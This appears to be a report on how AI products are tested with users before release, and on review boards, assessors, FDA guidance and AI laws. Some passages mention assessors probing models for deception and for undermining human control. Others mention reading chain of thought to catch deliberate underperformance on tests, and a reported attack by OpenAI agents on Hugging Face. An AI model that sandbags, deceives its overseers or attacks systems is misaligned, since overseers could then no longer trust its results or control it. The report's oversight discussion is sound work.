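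Not every update needs the whole plan. Correcting one entry in a list of drugs might need only the written cases and replay. But OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o case that there is no such thing as a "small" launch, and the assistant's developer should decide which tests to run based on how much the assistant's behaviour has changed rather than how much work the update took. A new model or a friendlier tone calls for new studies with people.

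### When a good average and a few alarming sessions disagree

Suppose that in the randomized trial, 47% of people choose the right level of care with the assistant, compared with 43% without it. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points. But in three sessions, the assistant told someone with signs of a stroke to lie down and rest.

Reviewers need to look at the stroke cases separately, because most of the average improvement may come from people with colds who decided not to go to hospital. If there were 3 failures among 300 people who had the assistant and received a stroke scenario, the failure rate is 1%, with a confidence interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. If 2,000 real conversations a month involve a possible stroke, the company should expect about 20 such failures each month, and perhaps as many as 58.

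They also need to know what happens without the assistant. Suppose 30 of 300 people in the control group chose to stay at home with signs of a stroke, compared with 18 of 300 in the assistant group, including the three who received the bad advice. The assistant then seems to prevent more errors than it causes. But the margin of error on this difference of four percentage points is slightly more than four points, so the benefit is uncertain too.

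The team should first ask clinicians who don't know the trial's overall result to confirm that the advice was dangerous. It can then send the same messages to the assistant a few hundred times, with small changes in wording, to find out what triggers the failure. Three rules would cover most of what it finds:

- If the failure is serious and repeatable, fix it before release, whatever the average. If no fix works, remove the function, for instance by having the assistant direct anyone with these symptoms to emergency services without assessing them.
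- If it is serious but the team can't reproduce it, hold the release for a larger test of that situation.
- If it is minor and easy to reverse, release the assistant and monitor the problem.

After a fix, the team has to check that the assistant doesn't now send people to hospital unnecessarily. An assistant that sends everyone with a headache would pass the stroke test but fill emergency departments with people who don't need to be there.

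A simpler rule that blocks the release after any alarming session would punish companies for testing thoroughly, since a large enough test of almost any system will produce one. Delay would also harm patients if the new version really gets more people with strokes to hospital. These are good reasons to spend a week finding the cause instead of abandoning the product, but they don't justify releasing it with a known and fixable danger.

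Averages can hide alarming results at every stage. In ARIA's travel example, model testing produced a score of 3.00 for violations, but the other four questions scored between 0 and 0.62, so the combined score was 0.72. OpenAI reports that 96.3% of GPT-5.5 Instant's replies in its simulated conversations complied with the policy on emotional reliance. If each conversation had 20 replies and violations were independent, 53% of conversations would contain at least one violation. Violations probably cluster, which would lower that share, but a reviewer would need to see the share of conversations with violations as well as the share of replies. Reports should also list serious violations separately.

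Sometimes two tests disagree because they cover different situations. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's difficult mental health conversations and slightly better in the A/B test, though the A/B evidence was weak. Both results could be right if the model improved in ordinary conversations and got worse in extreme ones. The OpenAI addendum says the online results have wide margins of error because serious cases are rare and the A/B tests are small. A good A/B result should therefore not outweigh a clear decline on the difficult conversations.

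A tester's vague unease is harder to weigh than a measured result because it has no rate or margin of error. Reviewers can give the tester a few days to turn the concern into a test. For the GPT-4o update, testers could have written 100 messages in which someone proposes a bad plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, and counted how often the old and new versions encouraged the plan.

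## Review boards, expert advisers and outside assessors

A disappointing trial or a tester's unease can delay a release only if someone with the authority to delay it learns of it. Some review bodies have that authority and others only advise. They also differ in who sits on them, when companies consult them, and what information they receive. They usually see far more information about the model than about its users.

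### Microsoft's committees

*Aether Committee*, a history on the website of the committee's chair, Eric Horvitz, describes one of the oldest arrangements. Horvitz and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, founded Aether in 2016 to bring together the company's experts in technology, ethics, law and policy. In 2017, one of its working groups proposed criteria for deciding which AI products needed a special review before deployment. A product counts as a "sensitive use" if its use or misuse has a significant probability of:

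- causing someone significant physical or psychological injury
- damaging a person's legal position or opportunities in life, such as access to credit, work or healthcare
- restricting human rights, such as privacy or freedom of expression

The medication assistant would qualify because a wrong dose can injure someone, and a program that screens job applicants would qualify because it affects their access to work.

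A committee with members from several fields then examines the product in depth, compares it with earlier cases and gives the product team guidance. The committee can hold a product back. Its reviews have led Microsoft to turn down some customers' projects and limit others, but the history gives no count, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. When Aether ran the reviews, it discussed the hardest cases in the full committee and sometimes gave senior leaders several options with the trade-offs of each.

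Aether helped create the Office of Responsible AI in 2019. That office now runs the Sensitive Uses review and oversees the company's rules for product teams, while Aether advises on new problems. Aether also organizes "Laser studies", in which experts from across the company spend weeks or months on one technology. Two of these studies covered GPT-4 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and the experts gave the product teams guidance months before public release, when teams can still change a design.

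The criteria work only if somebody recognizes the danger when a team proposes the product. The danger is obvious in a companion chatbot for bereaved people, but it might go unnoticed in an update that makes a general assistant slightly more agreeable. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that such a change can be harmful.

Microsoft and OpenAI also shared a Deployment Safety Board, whose job was to review new models for serious risks before release. In June 2024, The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing that used an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first disputed the account and later confirmed it. A rule that requires approval only for a full launch would not protect people in such a test. The board's present role is unclear. The board does not appear in Horvitz's history or in OpenAI's *Strengthening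 our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which describes the company's work with outside experts.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

All three companies make their own release decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the test results and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee, whose members don't manage the product, oversees them. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

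Google DeepMind's 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models describes an interdisciplinary Responsibility and Safety Council, which commented on tests and safeguards and set targets for evaluations in areas such as child safety. Setting a target before the results arrive makes a bad result harder to explain away, though it gives the council less power than a veto over release would.

Anthropic's 2024 policy left the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the policy. The company now also publishes Risk Reports. METR, which ran the trials with programmers, has reviewed several of these reports over the past year, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

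The OpenAI and Anthropic policies mainly concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. A finding that users accept wrong doses does not fit easily into either, so a company needs to decide separately who will act on it.

### Clinicians and psychologists

Two groups advise OpenAI on health and well-being, a Global Physician Network and an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. OpenAI describes their role as helping to guide its work, so neither appears to have a veto. Clinicians also help write and grade tests. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop the benchmark in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, while this one also covers ordinary stress, difficult relationships and people supporting someone else.

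Clinicians do not always agree on what makes a good reply. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that psychiatrists and psychologists had reviewed more than 1,800 model replies in serious mental health situations, and that experts who judged the same reply agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A company that consults only one psychologist could therefore pass a reply that another psychologist would reject. If it uses several raters, it can send the replies they disagree about to a larger panel.

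Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it was working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which was consulting clinicians, researchers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts. Including people with that experience is sensible because clinicians mostly meet people who have sought help or been referred, a group that excludes some of those who confide in chatbots.

Clinicians can read a transcript and recognize a missed warning sign or a reply that encourages a delusion, but they cannot tell from it whether a warm reply makes the user dependent. Studying dependence takes a longer trial, and clinicians can probably help most by deciding what the trial should measure and when researchers should withdraw a participant for safety.

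### What outside assessors do

An outside assessor can find faults that a company has missed or would prefer not to find. OpenAI has used outside assessors since GPT-4 and describes three kinds of work:

- In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early version of a model. Before the release of GPT-5, such teams tested its ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems.
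- In a methodology review, assessors check the company's methods instead of repeating its tests. OpenAI used this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its staff had retrained the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, which few outsiders have the equipment to do. The review took several weeks and changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations.
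- In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks of their own and fill in a survey. Biologists did this with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, using a version that would answer any request.

Expert probing comes closest to a study with users. The biologists rated how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They knew what a novice would need to learn, but they had to guess how a novice would use the answers. For example, an expert working through a scenario would probably not have predicted that some novices in the Active Site trial would hardly use the models.

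Assessors often see more than the public does. Some have tested models without safeguards, and some have read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Reading this reasoning can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a document on what it wants assessors to examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the document starts from the "safety claim", a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately, and states the assumptions and the remaining risk. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff kept to its conditions, and to test whether safeguards withstand attack. The company would get time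 to fix problems before assessors publish them, and could request redactions.

This definition allows safety claims about what happens when people use a model, as well as about what the model does on its own. For the health assistant in the release plan, one claim could be that adults with symptoms who use it choose the right level of care at most five percentage points less often than they would with their usual sources. The randomized trial would supply the evidence, and an assessor could check whether it supports the claim.

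### Assessors inside the company

Until recently, assessors mostly worked from outside with whatever access the company gave them for a particular test. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". His promise followed news that the company's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic made a similar commitment. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that "embedded" evaluators work inside the company, where they can watch a model develop, follow the decisions about it and talk to employees.

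OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms vary, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) show. METR's work at Anthropic, the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is further along:

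| | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone could detect it | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| Time | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Four months, with a team of six | Access announced in October 2026, findings published in November |
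| Main limit on publishing or access | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI | Restricted contact with employees | Anthropic can redact anything that is not public |
| What the assessor can tell the public about the limits | What it asked to see, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions | The conditions and limitations of its work | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |

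Critics consider OpenAI's version much narrower than Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's.

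The restriction on conversations also affects evidence about users, because an assessor who saw only documents and scores could easily miss a tester's unease about a model's tone.

Transluce's published terms do not give it a veto. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its unredacted report. Its findings can therefore reach people who can delay a launch. Anthropic likewise remains responsible for the safety of its models.

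Some assessors also argue that a review just before release comes too late. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that external deployment is no longer the important barrier for harm. This is a good argument about agents that could do damage on a company's own systems during development. It applies less to over-reliance or emotional dependence, since the public cannot come to rely on a model before its release.

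### How independent the assessors are

Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Financial independence is already hard to achieve. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, either directly or through free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some assessors decline payment. Transluce takes no money for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR has received access and free model use from several of the companies whose risks it has assessed.

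An assessor that takes no money from a company still needs its permission to carry out another assessment. This dependence may be harder to remove than a financial one, because an assessor can find other donors, but only OpenAI can provide access to its unreleased models. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who take part, screening them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

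Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Outsiders would need to know how much of Accenture's income comes from Anthropic to judge the firm by Anthropic's own standard.

Control over publication is a more direct problem. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing research from their work. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors, and several critical organizations have published reports after such a check. But the same wording could let a company withhold an unwelcome finding without readers knowing. Transluce and METR have the right to disclose the restrictions, which is a considerable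 improvement.

METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers know that evidence is missing and can see a description of what it concerned, but they have to take METR's word for how well it supports the conclusions.

METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This suggests that close cooperation had not stopped METR from criticizing the company. But the review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it concerned. Public criticism that comes this late can influence the next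 decision more than the one under review.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some outside assessors have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. Such ties could influence which risks an assessor chooses to measure, but they don't make the measurements wrong. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the field's independence and also about the state of its science, a problem that greater independence would not fix.

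One proposal is to standardize the depth of assessments. AVERI, an auditing organization that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has defined four levels of assurance. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports AVERI's argument that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to non-public information. Standard levels would help readers distinguish a week of testing through a public interface from months of work inside the company.

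### How much of this work involves users

Very little of this outside work involves ordinary users. None of the three kinds of assessment that OpenAI described in 2025 involves watching members of the public use a product, and the Transluce and Apollo pilots examine models and the tests that OpenAI runs on them. Accenture may know something about users because it helps businesses adopt AI, but its announced tasks are red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards.

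Assessors could run studies with people. SecureBio, which also works with Anthropic, helped run the computer study in which novices attempted biology problems. But a six-week pilot leaves little time to recruit participants and hardly any to follow them for a month.

Checking a company's existing user studies would be quicker. An assessor with access to the data could find out whether researchers chose the main outcome beforehand, who dropped out, and how the heaviest users fared. Transluce could make similar checks when it reviews OpenAI's tests for manipulation. In Google DeepMind's experiments, frequent attempts at manipulation did not necessarily succeed, so an assessor should ask whether OpenAI has compared its manipulation scores with the effects on people.

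### What university ethics boards leave out

Researchers at US universities generally need approval from an institutional review board (IRB) before they experiment on people. To protect participants in a trial of emotional dependence, an IRB would look at the consent form, the payment, the procedure for people in distress and what researchers tell participants afterwards.

An institutional review board (IRB) reviewing a user study of a chatbot would not consider what happens if a company later gives the same chatbot to millions of people. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) quotes the federal rule that boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Many boards also decline to review projects that study an algorithm, because these have no human participants. A team could therefore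 need approval to show a chatbot to 20 volunteers but not to build it. IRB approval of a company's user study means that the study treated its participants properly, but it is no evidence that the product is safe.

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to cover harm to society and to groups within it. The review works as follows:

1. Researchers who apply for a grant from a large AI programme at the university add a short statement of the project's main risks to society and how they will reduce them.
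2. The programme judges the scientific merit of the proposals as usual.
3. A panel reads the statements of the projects that the programme wants to fund. A recent panel had members from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy, anthropology and history.
4. The panel approves the project, sends comments or asks for a conversation. It may suggest new risks or people to consult, and the exchange can go several rounds.
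5. The programme releases the money only when the process is complete.

For example, researchers might propose an AI system that helps keep students from dropping out. The system could learn to focus on students who are easy to keep instead of those most at risk. To reduce this risk, the researchers could bring in an expert on inclusive education and test how well the system works for different groups.

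In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once on all the large proposals and 29% of the small ones. The most common concerns were harm to minority groups, a lack of diverse participants in the research plan, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again.

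These results are encouraging for a new procedure, but they come from researchers' own impressions. Bernstein and colleagues did not compare the projects with similar ones that had no review, or check whether the finished systems did less harm. People whose funding depends on a panel may also hold back criticism of it, although the interviewers came from outside the panel and the funding programme.

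The review happens before researchers have chosen their data and methods, when changes are easy to make. It cannot replace a check before release, because nobody yet knows how the system will behave or what users will do with it. The panel looks at each project again in its annual grant report, which helps somewhat. Voluntary checklists and advice sessions reach only the teams that already care enough to use them. Companies could instead get teams to take part the way this review does, by withholding a product's budget until its team has answered the panel.

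### User researchers and model developers

Even inside one company, the people who know the users and the people who build the model often struggle to work together. In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight people from industry: four AI developers, two product managers and two interface designers. All eight thought technical staff should draw up the first plan for an AI product, because others misjudge what is feasible. One said, "My PM [product manager] often overestimates what the model can achieve." But three admitted it was hard to turn technical specifications into choices their colleagues could understand and evaluate.

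A developer might write, for instance, that the medication assistant's training data will pair each question with one complete answer. A designer may see no reason to object. If the developer explained that the assistant will therefore rarely ask follow-up questions, the designer could point out that patients forget to mention their other medicines.

The researchers built a web tool in which developers describe each stage of the plan in a separate block. Designers and product managers then work through a checklist for each stage, and a language model simulates people the product might affect. In a test with 18 practitioners, people using the tool identified almost three times as many harmful design choices (195% more) as people using Google Docs and an existing framework. The harms they identified were also 15% more likely to occur, but these were harms that participants expected, and the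 study did not follow any product to see whether they happened. The simulated people may also be too reasonable, as simulated customers often are.

Earlier studies summarized by Wu and colleagues suggest why findings about users may fail to change a release. Companies often involve designers and user researchers only after building the system, when a major change would mean starting again. User researchers also tend to bring observations to developers who work with metrics, and somebody has to reconcile the two. A finding that four of 15 people misread a warning can look trivial beside an A/B test with a million users, even when the test didn't measure whether users understood the warning.

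Authority is another difficulty. Practitioners in one of these studies described a tension between individual responsibility for fairness decisions and having a designated approver. Bernstein and colleagues also cite research suggesting that it is often unclear who in an organization is responsible for ethics. A user researcher may then report a problem to a product manager who can delay a change to the interface but not the release of a model.

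Most of this research concerns early design or fairness and does not follow usability findings through to a launch meeting. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is one of the few public descriptions of that last step.

User researchers can make developers more likely to act on their findings by giving them something to count, such as how often the model puts the maximum dose at the end of a long reply. The company should also name one person who must respond to each serious finding before launch by fixing the problem, ordering a larger test or signing a written explanation of why the release can go ahead.

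## Government testing and legal requirements

AI companies created most of their review bodies voluntarily, and they are usually allowed to release a chatbot without first watching anyone use it. By contrast, if a user's mistake with a medical device could seriously hurt somebody, the US Food and Drug Administration generally expects the manufacturer to have tested the device with its intended users. Both supporters and opponents of similar rules for AI can cite this as an example.

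### What the FDA expects of medical devices

US regulations require medical device makers to validate their designs. FDA guidance recommends how to do this with users, but makers can use another method that satisfies the law.

FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) separates early tests from a final one. In early ("formative") tests, the team watches people use an unfinished design and changes it in response. The final validation test has to show that the intended users can use the finished product without serious errors. It has stricter conditions:

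- Participants represent the real users and live in the United States. The maker's own employees can take part only in rare cases.
- Each distinct group of users supplies at least 15 participants. Adults and children count as distinct groups, as do professionals and the public.
- Participants attempt every critical task, including rare ones if an error would be severe enough. The maker defines success for each task beforehand.
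- Participants get the same instructions and training as real users. If real users will get no training, neither do participants. After any training, the maker leaves a gap of an hour or more, because people forget.
- Nobody helps, and participants don't think aloud, since people don't normally do so when they use a device.

Afterwards the maker looks for the cause of each serious error. If it proposes a clearer warning or more training, it has to give the FDA data showing that the change works.

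For the medication assistant, adults asking for themselves, carers and teenagers would probably count as three groups of 15, or 45 participants in total. A group of 15 has a 79% chance of revealing an error that affects one user in ten, but only a 14% chance of revealing one that affects one in 100. The test can expose a bad design, but even if all 15 succeed, the true error rate could be as high as 18%, so it cannot show that serious errors are rare.

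The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency's expectations for validation tests have not fundamentally changed. Research Collective's *Revised Human Factors Guidance* lists new definitions, a shorter documentation section and the removal of an outline for the final report. The minimum of 15 should therefore still stand.

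Separate guidance covers how much of this evidence makers should submit before sale. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, describes three levels. For some changes to an existing device, a short summary is enough. If a new device has no critical tasks, or a change affects none, the maker explains why. Otherwise, the maker may have to submit a full report with a validation test, depending on how long people have used the interface for the same purpose, how complex it is, and how well existing safeguards control the risk. If the FDA treated the medication assistant as a device, its maker would probably have to submit the full report, because the assistant has critical tasks and no record of safe use.

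### AI-enabled devices

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA applies this thinking to devices that use AI. The guidance draws on an earlier principle that developers should examine the "Human-AI team" and not only the model. For a program that helps radiologists, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which specialists interpret images with and without the program. For a system that works largely independently, the model's own accuracy may matter more. Human factors validation is one of several possible kinds of evidence. The draft also asks makers to record which version of the device each patient had and to account for everyone who enrolled, both of which are easy to lose track of when the system changes during a trial.

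The FDA has not yet finalized this guidance. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include finishing it and issuing a first draft on generative AI.

For generative AI, the FDA has so far published a discussion paper, released in August 2026. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the agency is considering an approach modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. A device would first go through benchmarks and then "clinical confirmation", because benchmarks may miss problems with user interaction, workflow or particular groups of patients. The options for clinical confirmation are:

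- running the device on records of real patients
- "shadow deployment", in which it runs alongside normal care without affecting it
- consultations with standardized patients, usually actors who have learned a case
- having clinicians judge its output
- prospective studies, which follow new patients

These options would give very different results for a chatbot. The models in the Oxford trial did far better with complete written cases than with members of the public, so a test on well-organized records could miss the problem. An actor who has learned the symptoms may also mention details that a real patient would leave out. If makers could choose freely, they would have a reason to avoid the studies most likely to reveal a problem.

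The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the agency has suggested this before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to do it.

The FDA may take a long time to settle its policy on generative AI-enabled medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later. Covington also reports that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, even if another company supplies the underlying model. The finished device is the right thing to test, but the supplier may update its model without the manufacturer's consent, and the FDA is asking how manufacturers could detect such updates.

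### Health chatbots outside the device rules

These requirements apply only to products that count as medical devices, which depends mainly on their makers' intended use. The FDA's policy on general wellness products cites a 2016 law that removed software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the device rules. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that, to qualify for this exclusion, the software must be unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease. A chatbot that suggests breathing exercises for a calmer evening would therefore normally fall outside the rules, but they would probably apply if its maker sold it as a treatment for depression.

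An FDA advisory panel considered a hypothetical chatbot of the second kind. RAPS's *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots* reports that the panel hesitated to recommend it for children, adolescents or people at risk of suicide unless a clinician supervised its use.

Many real products are harder to classify. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 for tasks such as analysing test results and preparing for appointments. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026), the company does not intend it to make formal diagnoses. Martin, in *AI in Medicine*, argues that its intended use nevertheless includes diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should treat it as an unregulated medical device. By contrast, an opinion piece in Reason (2025) describes mental health chatbots as offering general coping skills rather than treatment. It argues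 that device rules would add paperwork and cost and make the products harder to get.

Covington points out that the FDA's discussion paper does not settle which software counts as a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* also acknowledges that developers can find it hard to tell whether their software is a device.

A product's intended use is a poor guide to whether its users need protection. A woman with chest pain can describe it to a licensed symptom checker, a wellness app or a general chatbot, and with any of them she can leave out the same detail and wrongly decide to stay at home. Of the three makers, only the symptom checker's might have to show the FDA how people like her use its product.

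### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies many systems used in hiring, education, credit and emergency triage as "high-risk", along with AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must be able to stay aware of the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 9 requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of whoever deploys the system. Providers must also test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

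None of these provisions explicitly requires a test with users. A provider might therefore try to comply by pointing to a warning, an explanation and a stop button. That would be weak evidence because warnings and explanations often fail to change what people do. A test with planted errors would show whether a recruiter notices when the system has ranked the wrong applicant first. The Act allows testing in real-world conditions, with safeguards for the people involved, but lets the provider decide whether to do it.

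The EU AI Act originally applied most of its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

The EU AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. As Paskov and colleagues note, the Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced ones. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The code lists "human uplift studies" as one example of an evaluation method, alongside benchmarks, red teaming and simulations, so a developer can sign it without running such a study. However, signatories must choose methods that suit the risk, and one of the risks they must assess is harmful manipulation. A developer would probably struggle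 to assess that risk convincingly without measuring the effect on people.

### State laws in the United States

California and New York have each passed a law on the most advanced models and another on companion chatbots:

| Law | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Large developers publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. | 1 January 2026 |
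| RAISE Act, New York | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 243, California | Companion chatbot operators keep a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. | 1 January 2026 |
| Companion chatbot law, New York | Operators keep a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. They remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. | 5 November 2025 |

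Paskov and colleagues describe SB 53 and the RAISE Act as requiring public reporting of safety evaluations. Neither law requires developers to include users in those evaluations, and both cover a narrow range of risks. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. This definition would not cover a thousand people separately taking a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice.

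The companion chatbot laws address harm to ordinary users by requiring features such as the reminder, but they do not require operators to test whether those features help. The reminder may not help, because a person could become more dependent without ever talking long enough to see it. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. Lawmakers could have required operators to compare versions with and without a feature, as a developer would when testing a warning.

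### Studies by government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, has run some of the largest studies of how AI affects people. Its researchers worked on the trial of friendly and distant versions of Llama and on *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in which nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed political issues with 19 models. Methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute reports that novices with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus as novices with only the internet.

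The trial of friendliness used a model that anyone could already download, and the persuasion study also used models that were already available. The uplift result describes a general trend rather than one unreleased product. The institute does test models before release, and in late 2024 it examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its American counterpart. The published reports describe automated tasks and work by experts, not trials with ordinary users. An institute that gets a model for a few weeks cannot follow people for a month, but developers can still use its findings to decide what to look for in the next model.

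The US framework of 2026 sets out pre-release tests of how well advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks. An executive order of 2 June called for the framework, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed it by the deadline. Participation is formally voluntary, but Lawfare (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, questions how voluntary it is, since in June the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks.

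Little else about the framework is public, and The Information (2026) reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any test compares what people can do with and without a model. Such a comparison would suit tests of hacking, because a model that attacks a network on its own poses a different danger from one that helps a beginner do it. But even a thorough hacking test would not measure users' over-reliance or dependence. NIST's ARIA pilot included everyday users, but it set no pass mark.

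### Should developers have a general duty to test with users?

A general duty would require every developer to test an AI system with its intended users before release. Supporters can argue that developers are in the best position to run these tests. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers have made this case to the FDA. These groups would prefer not to carry the liability themselves, but their argument has merit, because a clinic receives a finished product and has neither the earlier versions nor the money to run a trial whenever the model changes. Without a duty, a careful company also bears the cost and delay of testing while its competitor releases first.

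Experience with medical devices shows that such a duty is workable. Makers of glucose meters and injector pens recruit representative users, watch them attempt the dangerous steps and fix what goes wrong. They must also test their fixes, a requirement that is especially useful for AI, where the easiest response to a bad result is to add another line telling users to check the answer. It is harder to establish how many injuries the testing has prevented, because all makers of dangerous devices are supposed to do it, leaving no obvious comparison group.

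The same experience supports the critics. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) records that the agency first drafted a list of devices that needed human factors review in February 2016, replaced it with a broader draft in 2022 and published the final version in May 2026. A chatbot rule that took ten years would describe products no longer in use. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) also warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber represents the businesses that would pay for the tests, but it says that rules can be wrong "in either direction", so its argument is more about how rules are designed than whether they should exist.

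Frequent updates would multiply the cost of testing. A company that updated the medication assistant every month and repeated the 45-person test each time would need 540 sessions a year. A large developer could easily afford this, but a firm with five employees might have to stop updating, even to fix faults. In *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a Microsoft podcast on lessons from other industries, Craig Deckard notes that small businesses cannot devote the same resources to testing and that shared, standard methods would help them. A public library of scenarios with agreed answers would save a small firm much of the preparation, though it would still have to recruit participants.

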